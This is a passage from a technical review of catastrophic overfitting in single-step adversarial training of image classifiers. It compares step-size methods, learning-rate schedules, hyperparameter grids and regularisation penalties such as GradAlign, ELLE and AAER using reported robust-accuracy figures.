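| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 12/255 | 7.6/255 | Collapsed |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | Collapsed |
| FGSM-RS | 9/255 | 11.25/255 | 8.0/255 | Healthy |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 12.5/255 | 8.9/255 | Collapsed |

Perturbation length predicts most of the order in which the methods collapse. One exception is FGSM-RS at a radius of 9/255, which does not collapse even though its perturbations are as long as those of plain FGSM at 8/255, which does. The random start must therefore have some effect besides shortening the perturbations.

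The argument also has a gap, because the formula measures the distance from the unaltered image to the attacked one, while FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random starting point. At the usual settings, the root-mean-square distance from that point to the attacked image is about 7.6/255 per pixel, so the advantage over plain FGSM's 8/255 is smaller than the lemma suggests.

### More noise and no clipping

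In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which goes against the length account outright. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method uses a larger random start than FGSM-RS and does not clip the result back into the allowed region. Without clipping, the noise and the step simply add up. For noise uniform between $-a$ and $a$, the length per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + a^2/3}$$

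This length is $1.15\,\varepsilon$ when $\alpha$ and $a$ both equal $\varepsilon$, or 9.2/255 at the usual radius, and more noise increases it. If length determined when training collapses, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than plain FGSM.

N-FGSM raises the perturbation radius at which FGSM training fails, but not above 8/255 on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues trained models with both methods at that radius and tested them with AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM scored 15.52% and plain FGSM 0.00%. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, N-FGSM scored only 1.90% and FGSM 0.42%. The comparison gives one accuracy per method and dataset with no spread, so it doesn't show whether a configuration always fails on PathMNIST or only usually does.

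### A different step for each image

Because images with large input gradients cause collapses first, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* proposes a method, ATAS, that gives them shorter steps. For each image $i$ it keeps a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient norm, and sets

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $c$ set the scale of the step and cap it at $\gamma/c$, which the researchers set to 16/255. Images with steep gradients get shorter steps than the rest. ATAS also starts each attack from the perturbation it found for that image in the previous epoch, so even an image with short steps can reach the edge of the allowed region over time.

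The best evidence for ATAS comes from comparing results on two networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS reached 42.95% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 but 0.00% with WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider network. ATAS reached 45.38% and 48.72%. Part of this stability comes from the starting point, because ATTA, an older method that also reuses earlier perturbations but has one fixed step size, did not collapse on either network (42.51% and 46.84%). ATTA does collapse when its step is too long. A separate run trained the wide network with adaptive steps and ordinary random starts. It did not collapse, although its steps averaged 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 of the run it was compared with. A long average step is apparently safe if images with steep gradients get shorter steps.

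They also varied the ceiling $\gamma/c$ from 12/255 to 20/255 on the ResNet-18:

| Radius | Lowest AutoAttack accuracy | Highest AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 45.20% | 45.60% |
| 12/255 | 30.56% | 31.21% |
| 16/255 | 20.94% | 21.38% |

There is no sudden drop anywhere in that range, even though 16/255 is far beyond the radius where FGSM-RS fails. But the tables don't report the spread over seeds, so a configuration that collapses in one run out of ten could easily look just as smooth.

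A 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues also gives each image its own step size, which, according to Teymourian and colleagues, depends on how closely the starting noise aligns with the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues don't list the method among their baselines, so their comparison doesn't show whether its threshold moved or disappeared.

### SORA and the return of variety

Teymourian and colleagues, writing in 2026, brought the idea of variety back in a sharper form. They took a collapsed network and attacked it with FGSM steps of many different lengths, including negative ones, which go against the gradient. Accuracy was high at 6/255 and at −2/255, but fell sharply at 2/255 and at −6/255. If the loss were anywhere near linear, accuracy would fall steadily as the step grew. They call the pattern epsilon overfitting: the network copes with the step length it met in training and fails at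 lengths in between. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner experiment still stands, so a fixed length cannot be enough to cause a collapse when the attack takes several steps.)

Their method, SORA, adjusts the step during training and then randomises it. Let $g$ be the gradient at the random starting point, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image. The ratio $p^\top g' / \|g\|_1$ is 1 if the gradient has not changed between the two points, and falls as the loss bends. SORA keeps a running average $v$ of this ratio and sets the longest allowed step to

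$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

Each colour value of each pixel then gets its own step, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The method adds almost no computation, because the ordinary weight update already produces nearly everything needed for $g'$. The step for one batch relies on measurements from earlier batches, which assumes that the network changes little in between.

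At a radius of 8/255, the cap of $2\varepsilon$ applies whenever $v$ is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, this was true for all but a few early batches. The adaptive rule was hardly active there, so something else, such as the random steps, must have kept the network healthy. SORA clips perturbations to the valid range of pixel values but not to the radius, so at the cap they are about $1.29\,\varepsilon$ long, or 10.3/255 per pixel. This is the clearest evidence against length as the deciding factor.

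The results differed on PathMNIST, where the rule kept readjusting the step size. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random steps instead lowered it by only 0.2 points. It seems that either randomness or a well-chosen step size can keep the feedback loop from starting, and that which one is needed depends on the data.

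SORA comes closest to removing the threshold. Using one fixed set of hyperparameter values, Teymourian and colleagues report no collapse across six datasets and four kinds of network. On PathMNIST, they report 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Their main comparison keeps the radius at 8/255, so it tests whether the threshold returns with new data or a new network, but not at a larger radius. Their main tables, like those for ATAS, do not report the spread across seeds.

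### Where the threshold lies

A sweep varies one setting and holds the others fixed, so the threshold it finds is specific to those fixed settings. The 11/255 threshold applies to FGSM-RS with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic schedule. It carries over poorly to a different network or dataset, as the WideResNet's collapse and the SVHN results show.

The learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can also make a collapse more likely, as Wong and colleagues noted. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their PGD-2 training did not collapse at 8/255, although another group had seen PGD-2 collapse. They suspected that their cyclic schedule made the difference, possibly by acting as a kind of early stopping. With longer training, 10/255 may therefore no longer be safe.

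Even for its own combination, the threshold is less exact than a figure like 11/255 makes it seem. If one run in five collapses at a certain step size, three seeds will all avoid collapse about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51), and the step size will look safe. Likewise, if four runs in five collapse, all three seeds will collapse about half the time, and the step size will look unusable. The five seeds behind the 9/255 limit help somewhat, but with a collapse rate of one in five, they would still all avoid collapse about a third of the time.

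The mean is also misleading when the three runs at one step size disagree. Two runs at 46% and one at zero average 31%, which looks like a gentle decline on a curve unless the reader notices the large error bar. The collapse rate must rise from low to high somewhere around 11/255, but finding out whether it rises within a fraction of a brightness level or over two or three levels would take dozens of runs per step size.

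## Learning rate, training length and joint tuning of all settings

The limits found so far, a step of 11/255 and a radius of 9/255, both come from 30-epoch runs in which the learning rate rises once and falls once. Wong and colleagues warned about schedules and numbers of epochs but published no measurements with the warning. Later papers include some, but they changed other things along with the schedule. Joint tuning studies separate these effects better because they train a network with every combination of the chosen settings, but this leaves little computing time for repeating any one combination.

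### Two learning-rate schedules

A cyclic run reaches its highest learning rate, $r_{\max}$, halfway through. If it lasts $N$ epochs, the rate at epoch $t$ is

$$r(t) = r_{\max}\left(1 - \left|\frac{2t}{N} - 1\right|\right)$$

Wong and colleagues set $r_{\max}$ for each training method as high as possible without the training loss diverging. This gave 0.2 for both FGSM-RS, which they usually trained for 30 epochs, and PGD, which they trained for 40.

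The 200-epoch stepwise schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The learning rates summed over all epochs total 3.0 for the 30-epoch cycle and 10.55 for the stepwise schedule, so a stepwise run can move the weights a good deal further, with nearly all of that movement coming before the first cut.

Changing the number of epochs in a cyclic schedule stretches or shrinks the whole cycle, which changes the learning rate throughout training. At epoch 15, for example, the learning rate is back to zero in a 15-epoch run but at its peak in a 30-epoch run. Wong and colleagues trained each method over a range of lengths, with three runs per length, to find the shortest that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD needed 10 epochs and FGSM-RS needed 15. "Free" adversarial training, which replays each batch several times and uses one gradient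 for both the attack and the weight update, needed 80.

Training length can decide which method looks better. On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, FGSM-RS reached 30.18% robust accuracy in 15 epochs. Free training reached 22.18% in 15 epochs, 27.08% in 30, and 31.08% in the 92 epochs of its original recipe, which also replayed each batch four times instead of three. Wong and colleagues cautioned that they had not tuned the short schedule for free training.

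### FGSM-RS over 200 epochs

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 with the stepwise schedule and tested the final model without early stopping. At a radius of 8/255, training collapsed whenever the attack step was longer than the radius. That rules out the step of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues had recommended. Putting the two papers side by side gives this comparison:

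| Attack step size | Cyclic, 30 epochs | Stepwise, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.01% | 43.57 ± 0.30% |
| 10/255 | 46.06% | Collapsed |

The schedule makes almost no difference with the shorter step but a large difference with the longer one, so the best setting in the left column is a poor choice in the right column.

The radius limits moved in the same direction. Plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 5/255 over 200 epochs, compared with 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs. FGSM-RS worked up to 8/255, compared with 9/255, even though the longer runs used a smaller step ($\alpha = \varepsilon$ instead of $1.25\,\varepsilon$). At a radius of 16/255, the long runs collapsed once the step exceeded half the radius. In all three sweeps, the largest safe step for FGSM-RS was 8/255, whatever the radius. This match may partly reflect the spacing of the tested values, but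 it suggests that a fixed ratio of step to radius is a poor rule.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that catastrophic overfitting happens regardless of the learning-rate schedule. Neither schedule prevents it, but the limits differ, and the two studies differed in more than the number of epochs. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 11,700 weight updates, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with batches of 256, or 39,200 updates. The peak learning rate was 0.2 in one study and 0.1 in the other. Neither study ran both schedules with everything else fixed, so the table above can't separate the effect of training length from the effects of learning rate and batch size.

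The timing of collapses gives a partial answer for plain FGSM at 8/255:

| Schedule | Length | When plain FGSM collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 30 epochs | About epoch 23 |
| OneCycle | 100 epochs | Epochs 19–21 (three seeds) |
| Stepwise | 200 epochs | About epoch 13 |

In the stepwise run, the collapse came 87 epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, so neither the cut nor the remaining 187 epochs can have caused it. The same run would have collapsed even if stopped after 30 epochs, so the length of training hardly matters for an attack this far over its limit.

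Training length could matter a lot for an attack close to the limit. Suppose a configuration has a 1% chance of collapsing in each epoch. It would complete 30 epochs without collapsing 74% of the time ($0.99^{30}$), but 200 epochs only 13% of the time. A constant chance per epoch is surely too simple, since Pan's three seeds all collapsed within three epochs of one another. But any risk that persists through training would lower the apparent limit in a longer run, even if the attack's effect on the network stayed the same.

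The 100-epoch schedule of the FastAT benchmark looks like an intermediate case, because the results for FGSM-RS evidently differed between seeds. In Pan's comparison of the benchmark's released results, FGSM-RS averaged 43.09 ± 5.33% under AutoAttack, whereas most of the stable methods had a standard deviation below 0.7 points.

Single-step training can still work over a long schedule. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stopped clipping the FGSM-RS perturbation back to the allowed region, the working radius over 200 epochs rose from 8/255 to 11/255, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 47.56 ± 0.37%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a single-step attack based on the $\ell^p$ norm, without random noise, for 200 epochs on a WideResNet-28-10, and reports no collapse on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. These runs used the Adam optimiser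 with a learning rate of 0.001, so they test a third kind of schedule rather than either of the first two. The description of the long runs does not give the number of seeds, and a small number could miss an occasional collapse.

### Robust overfitting after a cut in the learning rate

Long schedules have a second cost, robust overfitting, which affects multi-step training as well. In the runs of Rice and colleagues, the size of the decline depended on the dataset:

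| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Average over the last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, they continued training publicly released robust networks. In a series of WideResNets of different widths, the wider networks were more robust, but at every width the final network was clearly worse than the best one saved during training.

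Because the decline began after an abrupt cut in the learning rate, the researchers tried smoother schedules, including one with many small cuts over 500 epochs. The curves became smoother but still declined. Every smooth schedule also had a lower peak than the stepwise one, so the abrupt cut seems to produce the best network, even though the decline starts after it.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) confirmed that gradual schedules do not prevent robust overfitting. With cosine and linear decay, severe overfitting began after about epoch 130. The paper explains this by treating adversarial training as a game between the attacker, who alters the images, and the trainer, who adjusts the weights. A small learning rate gives the trainer an advantage by letting it fit fine details, and the network begins to memorise the faint patterns that the attack adds to training images. For example,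 an attacked picture of a cat may carry patterns typical of dogs while its label remains "cat". The network then learns to associate those patterns with cats, which misleads it when it sees real dogs.

This account predicts, for example, that if the training attack often turns cats into dogs, the finished network will often mistake dogs for cats on test images. The paper found that this symmetry between classes grew stronger as robust overfitting progressed, and that it also appeared with cosine and linear decay. Wei and colleagues attribute the same decline in robust accuracy to the loss of features that classes share. Both explanations fit the observation that the decline occurs only at a low learning rate, even if the rate was lowered gradually.

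Averaging over seeds combines the accuracy lost to robust overfitting with the accuracy lost to collapses, so anyone comparing training lengths needs each run's accuracy curve to tell the two apart.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Rice and colleagues showed that the choice of epoch could account for most of the progress that newer methods claimed over plain PGD training. Their main example was TRADES, which penalizes a network for predicting differently on clean and attacked images. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. When they ran the released code, the best checkpoint reached 55.9% and the final network only 49.4%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint under the same attack.

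Those checkpoints were the best on the test images, which gives the result a small unfair advantage. Choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images removes this advantage with almost no loss of robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18 variant, the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. The FastAT benchmark has since adopted this practice for every method.

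They then tried to replace early stopping with regularisation. Each row below uses the best value they found for that method's own setting. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and the last method adds unlabelled images with labels predicted by another classifier.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
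| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay ($\ell_2$ penalty) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

In the early-stopping row, the second figure is for the network that the validation images selected.

Weight decay performs worst at the end of training, even after a sweep over its strength. Weak values left the robust overfitting in place, and values strong enough to remove it hindered learning. The best value is 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.005 in a caption. Both are far above the benchmark's 0.0005. Because these runs used PGD-10, the sweep can't show whether weight decay changes how often single-step training collapses.

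Weight averaging has proved more useful than any of the penalties. In the benchmark's released results, PGD training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. That gain is about six points, while the five best published fast methods are within 0.6 points of one another. If only one method in a comparison used weight averaging, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the averaging.

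### A grid over nine settings

A step size of 10/255 becomes unsafe at 200 epochs. A sweep over step sizes at 30 epochs would miss this, and so would a sweep over the number of epochs at a step size of 8/255, because the failure requires both the larger step and the longer training. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. Finding one requires varying both settings together.

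Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tuned the settings jointly on the largest scale. They tested 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU hours, an average of 2.6 hours per configuration. The grid covered a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each at two perturbation radii.

Their runs could have two phases, ordinary training on clean images followed by adversarial training, because earlier work had found this cheaper than using attacked images from the start. The nine settings were

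- the learning rate, momentum and batch size, chosen separately for each phase (six settings with two values each),
- the step size of the PGD attack (two values),
- the share of the training budget given to the adversarial phase (five values), and
- the share of attacked images in each batch of that phase (four values).

Momentum controls how much of the previous weight update carries over into the next one. Multiplying the number of values for each setting gives $2^6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ combinations. If both phases had to share the same learning rate, momentum and batch size, there would be only $2^3 \times 2 \times 5 \times 4 = 320$. Mendes and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 20 and the number of epochs from 1 to 16.

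They wanted to know whether the larger search is worth its cost. Their measure was the relative reduction in error:

$$\frac{E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{different}}}{E_{\text{same}}} \times 100\%$$

According to the abstract, separate settings for the two phases reduce clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%. These maxima are taken over all settings of the ordinary phase, including bad ones, so they show how much someone could lose by carrying an unsuitable learning rate into the adversarial phase. Someone who tunes properly would compare the best shared configuration with the best separate one, which reduced clean error by 9% and adversarial error by 5% on average. A 5% reduction turns an adversarial error of 60% into 57%. The largest gain in this comparison was about 30%, for the SVHN network at the larger radius with only 30% of the epochs in the adversarial phase.

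Even the 5% probably slightly overstates the benefit of the larger search. That search includes every configuration in the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse, and the best of eight times as many noisy results tends to look better by luck alone.

The clearest interaction was between the learning rate and the phase. Among the ten largest improvements, the better networks used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that more cautious settings help because a network that already classifies clean images well needs only small weight changes. The radius also mattered. On SVHN, the 90th percentile of the reduction in clean error was 50% at a radius of 4/255 and 65% at 8/255.

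Each run lasts at most 16 epochs, so the grid provides no evidence about long schedules or robust overfitting. It also includes only two learning rates, 0.1 and 0.01, so a threshold between them would appear only as one good value and one bad one.

### Tuning with a cheap attack

Mendes and colleagues also asked whether FGSM could replace PGD during tuning. A researcher would train every candidate configuration with FGSM, which takes less compute, then train only the most promising ones with PGD. This works if configurations that do well under FGSM training also do well under 20-step PGD training.

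On ImageNet, the correlation between the two was above 95% at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. On SVHN, it was around 70% at 4/255 and fell as low as 53% for adversarial error at 8/255. With five-step or ten-step PGD, the correlation stayed above 80% in every case. They attribute the weak results for FGSM to its known failures at larger radii, including catastrophic overfitting. If that is right, FGSM is a good guide to tuning as long as no configuration collapses. Once some do, the ranking partly reflects which configurations avoid collapse under FGSM, which is irrelevant to someone who plans to train with PGD.

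Mendes and colleagues built the idea into an automatic tuning algorithm that chooses the number of attack steps for each trial. On SVHN, it found equally good settings 2.1 times faster than the same algorithm with a fixed number of steps. They ran each tuning algorithm with 20 seeds, but the algorithms looked up results in the recorded grid instead of training new networks. The spread over those seeds therefore reflects randomness in the search but not in training. They do not describe repeating the training run for any configuration in the grid.

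### A grid with ten runs per configuration

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier, smaller grid with repeats in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*. They combined five training radii with ten values for the share of attacked images in each batch, and trained each of the 50 combinations ten times with PGD, on MNIST and on SVHN. They tested every model at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

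On MNIST, robust accuracy mostly rose with both settings and then fell sharply when the radius was at least 0.3 and every image was attacked. They explain the fall by the size of the network, which was too small to learn from such hard images. The SVHN results had several peaks and valleys. The search that followed the grid turned up two SVHN settings of similar robustness:

| Training radius | Share of attacked images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
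|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 48% | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| 0.032 | 22% | 38.3% | 85.6% |

The second loses less than two points of robustness and gains almost 15 points of clean accuracy. Duesterwald and colleagues found it by searching over the radius and the share of attacked images at once, under a limit on the loss of clean accuracy. A sweep that varied only the share and held the radius at 0.049 could not have found it.

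The hilly shape of the SVHN surface needs more caution. Its plot uses cubic interpolation to turn 50 measured combinations into a 30-by-30 grid, which can create bumps between measurements. The paper also shows only the average of the ten runs for each combination, so a valley at 20% could be a bad setting where all ten runs scored near 20%, or an unreliable one where five scored near 40% and five near zero. Readers would need the individual results of the 500 runs on each dataset to tell these cases apart.

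### A learning rate for each kind of attack

The best settings also depend on how the researcher measures robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied two attackers who cannot see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against substitute networks, hoping they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered images to the target and learns from its outputs. The study used ordinary training on clean images, so its results don't carry over directly to adversarial training.

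They swept the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time, averaging each point over three runs. They then searched all four settings together, trying 100 configurations. These are the results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Under the transfer attack | Under the query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
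| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Best of the joint search | 87% | 51% | 30% |

Lowering the learning rate strengthens the defence against the transfer attack but weakens it against the query attack. Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness. A high learning rate leads to a loss surface that bends less around each image, so an attacker with 500 queries has to change the image more to succeed. But the substitute networks used in the transfer attack are also smooth, and attacks transfer easily between similar networks. A low learning rate makes the target less smooth and its gradients less like those of the substitutes. The substitutes all had the default training settings, so an attacker who trained some with a low learning rate might make the transfer attack more effective.

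In the sweep, changing the learning rate made the model more robust to one attack but less robust to the other. The joint search avoided much of this trade-off by also tuning the other three settings, and it found a configuration that did better against both attacks than any learning rate in the table. Because this configuration was the best of 100 trials, some of its score is probably due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain its 17-point lead over the learning rate of 0.0001 under the query attack. Adversarial training still beat it by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack.

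### One run per configuration

A grid with a single run in each cell still provides many runs for comparing two values of one setting. With the network, radius, training length, attack strength and budget split fixed, Mendes and colleagues had 512 combinations. Half of them use the low learning rate in the adversarial phase and half use the high one, and every other setting is equally common in both halves. Comparing the two halves is like repeating an experiment 256 times on each side, even though no configuration appears twice.

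A rough calculation shows how well this works. Suppose that healthy runs reach 46%, collapsed runs reach zero, and every configuration has a collapse rate of 20%. The standard deviation of a single run is then $46 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 18.4$ points. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is

$$18.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{256} + \frac{1}{256}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

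The grid would therefore detect an average effect of five points quite reliably. It would estimate an interaction between two settings with two values each just as precisely, if the interaction is measured as half the difference between the first setting's effects at the two values of the second.

About 100 of the 512 configurations would show zero robust accuracy by chance, and their individual results would look the same as those of configurations that always fail. Neighbouring cells offer some help in telling them apart if the collapse rate changes gradually across the grid. They are least informative near a threshold, where the rate may change abruptly.

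In a grid with one run per cell, the best-scoring cell is the least trustworthy, because a single run can hide even a very high collapse rate. Pan's own training method, before he added a safeguard, collapsed on two of four CIFAR-10 seeds. The two surviving seeds averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, higher than any published fast method in the benchmark, but the mean over all four seeds was 29.1%. With only one run, this configuration would have about an even chance of looking like the best one available.

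## Sweeps of regularisation weights and of the settings of remedies

Many methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting add a penalty $\Omega$ to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\Omega$$

Setting the regularisation weight $\lambda$ to zero gives the unprotected method, so a very small weight can't lower the collapse rate much. With a very large weight, the penalty outweighs the classification loss and the network learns little. The useful weights lie in between. A remedy is more sensitive when this range is narrower or shifts further as the radius or the dataset changes.

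### GradAlign

A single attack step works only while nearby gradients agree, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure of gradient alignment into a penalty, GradAlign:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

GradAlign's penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients. Reducing it requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. In the FastAT benchmark, PGD-10 takes about 3.5 times as long as FGSM, so GradAlign saves little time over PGD-10.

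The researchers searched for the best weight at radii of 8/255 and 16/255, then drew a straight line through the two values on a logarithmic scale to get the rest. For CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255, their line is

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.2 \times 10^{(\varepsilon - 8)/8}$$

so the weight grows tenfold for every 8/255. On SVHN, it grows more slowly from a much higher start:

| Radius | Weight on CIFAR-10 | Weight on SVHN |
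|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.03 | 1.66 |
| 4/255 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| 8/255 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 12/255 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| 16/255 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At the usual radius, the regularisation weight for SVHN is 12.5 times the weight for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet sweep covered only 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.01 was chosen for radii 2/255 and 4/255 and 0.1 for 6/255. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN weights were chosen by results on test images, which probably makes the reported accuracies slightly too high.

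The GradAlign weights were effective. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with GradAlign averaged 28.88 ± 0.70% accuracy under PGD-50-10 over five seeds, while FGSM and FGSM-RS both ended at zero. At 8/255 on SVHN, FGSM with GradAlign averaged 42.08 ± 0.25%.

A separate sweep at 16/255 tested other weights with three seeds each. The best weight was 2, and every weight from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. With small weights, either the mean was zero or it was somewhat higher with a large standard deviation, because some seeds collapsed and others did not. With large weights, accuracy declined slowly, by a few points in every run. A high weight is therefore probably the safer choice when the right one is unknown.

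Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that GradAlign is robust to the exact choice of $\lambda$. A sixteenfold range of $\lambda$ supports this conclusion, but only for one radius on one dataset. The weight of 0.2 that they tuned for a radius of 8/255 lies just below that range.

They also trained at 24/255 and 32/255 with a weight of 2 and saw no collapse over three seeds. For these runs they lowered the peak learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1, so the penalty may not be the only reason training didn't collapse.

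Two older penalties make a useful comparison. One penalizes the squared length of the input gradient. The other, CURE, penalizes the squared change in the gradient between the clean image and the FGSM-attacked one. The researchers added each to FGSM training and chose its weight by grid search. All accuracies are under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, over five seeds:

| Penalty | Weight at 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Weight at 16/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
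|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1,000 | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 2,000 | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 700 | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 20,000 | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 0.2 | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 2 | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

At 8/255, the choice of penalty hardly matters once its weight is tuned. At 16/255, CURE needs a weight 29 times larger, and the penalty on gradient length gives unstable results even at the best weight in the grid.

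### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, set out to get the benefit of GradAlign without the second differentiation. Their penalty, ELLE, uses only values of the loss. Training draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the allowed region around an image and a random proportion $s$ between 0 and 1, and takes the point $x_c = (1-s)\,x_a + s\,x_b$ on the line between them. The penalty is

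$$\Omega = \big|L(x_c) - (1-s)\,L(x_a) - s\,L(x_b)\big|^2$$

If the loss is linear in the region, its value at $x_c$ is the weighted average of its values at the two ends, and the penalty is zero. For a smooth network, the difference inside the bars is approximately $-\tfrac{1}{2}s(1-s)$ times the second derivative of the loss along the line, so ELLE in effect penalises curvature with little computation.

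Abad Rocamora and colleagues also chose their weights by grid search, and used a weight of 5,000 at a radius of 8/255. This is 25,000 times the GradAlign weight for the same radius, but the two weights are not comparable, because squared errors in a nearly linear network are tiny.

In the first 15 epochs, ELLE kept the linearity error at a tenth of its level in plain FGSM training, although neither had collapsed yet. ELLE's designers concluded that much of the penalty was unnecessary and developed an adaptive version, ELLE-A. The penalty's weight starts at zero and jumps to its maximum whenever a batch's linearity error exceeds the mean of all earlier errors by two standard deviations. It then shrinks by a constant factor with each batch that stays below this threshold.

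The adaptive version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.78 ± 0.95% to 44.32 ± 0.04% at 8/255 but made no real difference at 16/255 (18.03% against 18.28%). It also has more settings than the original: the maximum weight, the rate of decay and the size of the jump that counts as unusual. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of batches would exceed the two-standard-deviation threshold by chance, or nine per epoch with batches of 128 images, so the penalty would switch on regularly even in a healthy run.

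In the same experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues independently tested GradAlign. At 16/255, they measured accuracies of 17.46 ± 1.71% under AutoAttack and 44.35 ± 15.32% on clean images, compared with 20.56 ± 0.36% and 58.46 ± 0.22% in the original experiments. The 15-point spread on clean images means that at least one run went badly wrong, in a setup much like the one where GradAlign had looked stable.

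Similarly, ELLE's inventors report no collapses on short or long schedules, but its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the FastAT benchmark was 32.46 ± 25.27%. They coined the term "delayed" catastrophic overfitting for methods that avoid collapse at one radius or training length but collapse at a larger radius or over longer training. The term fits many remedies.

### Abnormal examples

An attack step should raise the loss, but after a collapse it often lowers it. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) call the training images for which this happens abnormal adversarial examples in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. When they trained with FGSM-RS at 16/255, a few of these examples existed well before the collapse at epoch 9. Their number rose 19-fold in that epoch and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next.

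Leaving the abnormal examples out of training only delayed the collapse, so Lin and colleagues penalize them instead. For a batch of $m$ images with $n$ abnormal ones, their penalty (AAER) is

$$\Big(\lambda_1 \frac{n}{m}\Big)\Big(\lambda_2\, A + \lambda_3 \max(B_{\text{abn}} - B_{\text{norm}},\, 0)\Big)$$

$A$ is the average amount by which the attack lowered the loss on the abnormal images. $B_{\text{abn}}$ and $B_{\text{norm}}$ measure how far, on average, the attack moved the network's outputs on abnormal and normal images respectively. The second part therefore applies only when outputs move further on abnormal images than on normal ones.

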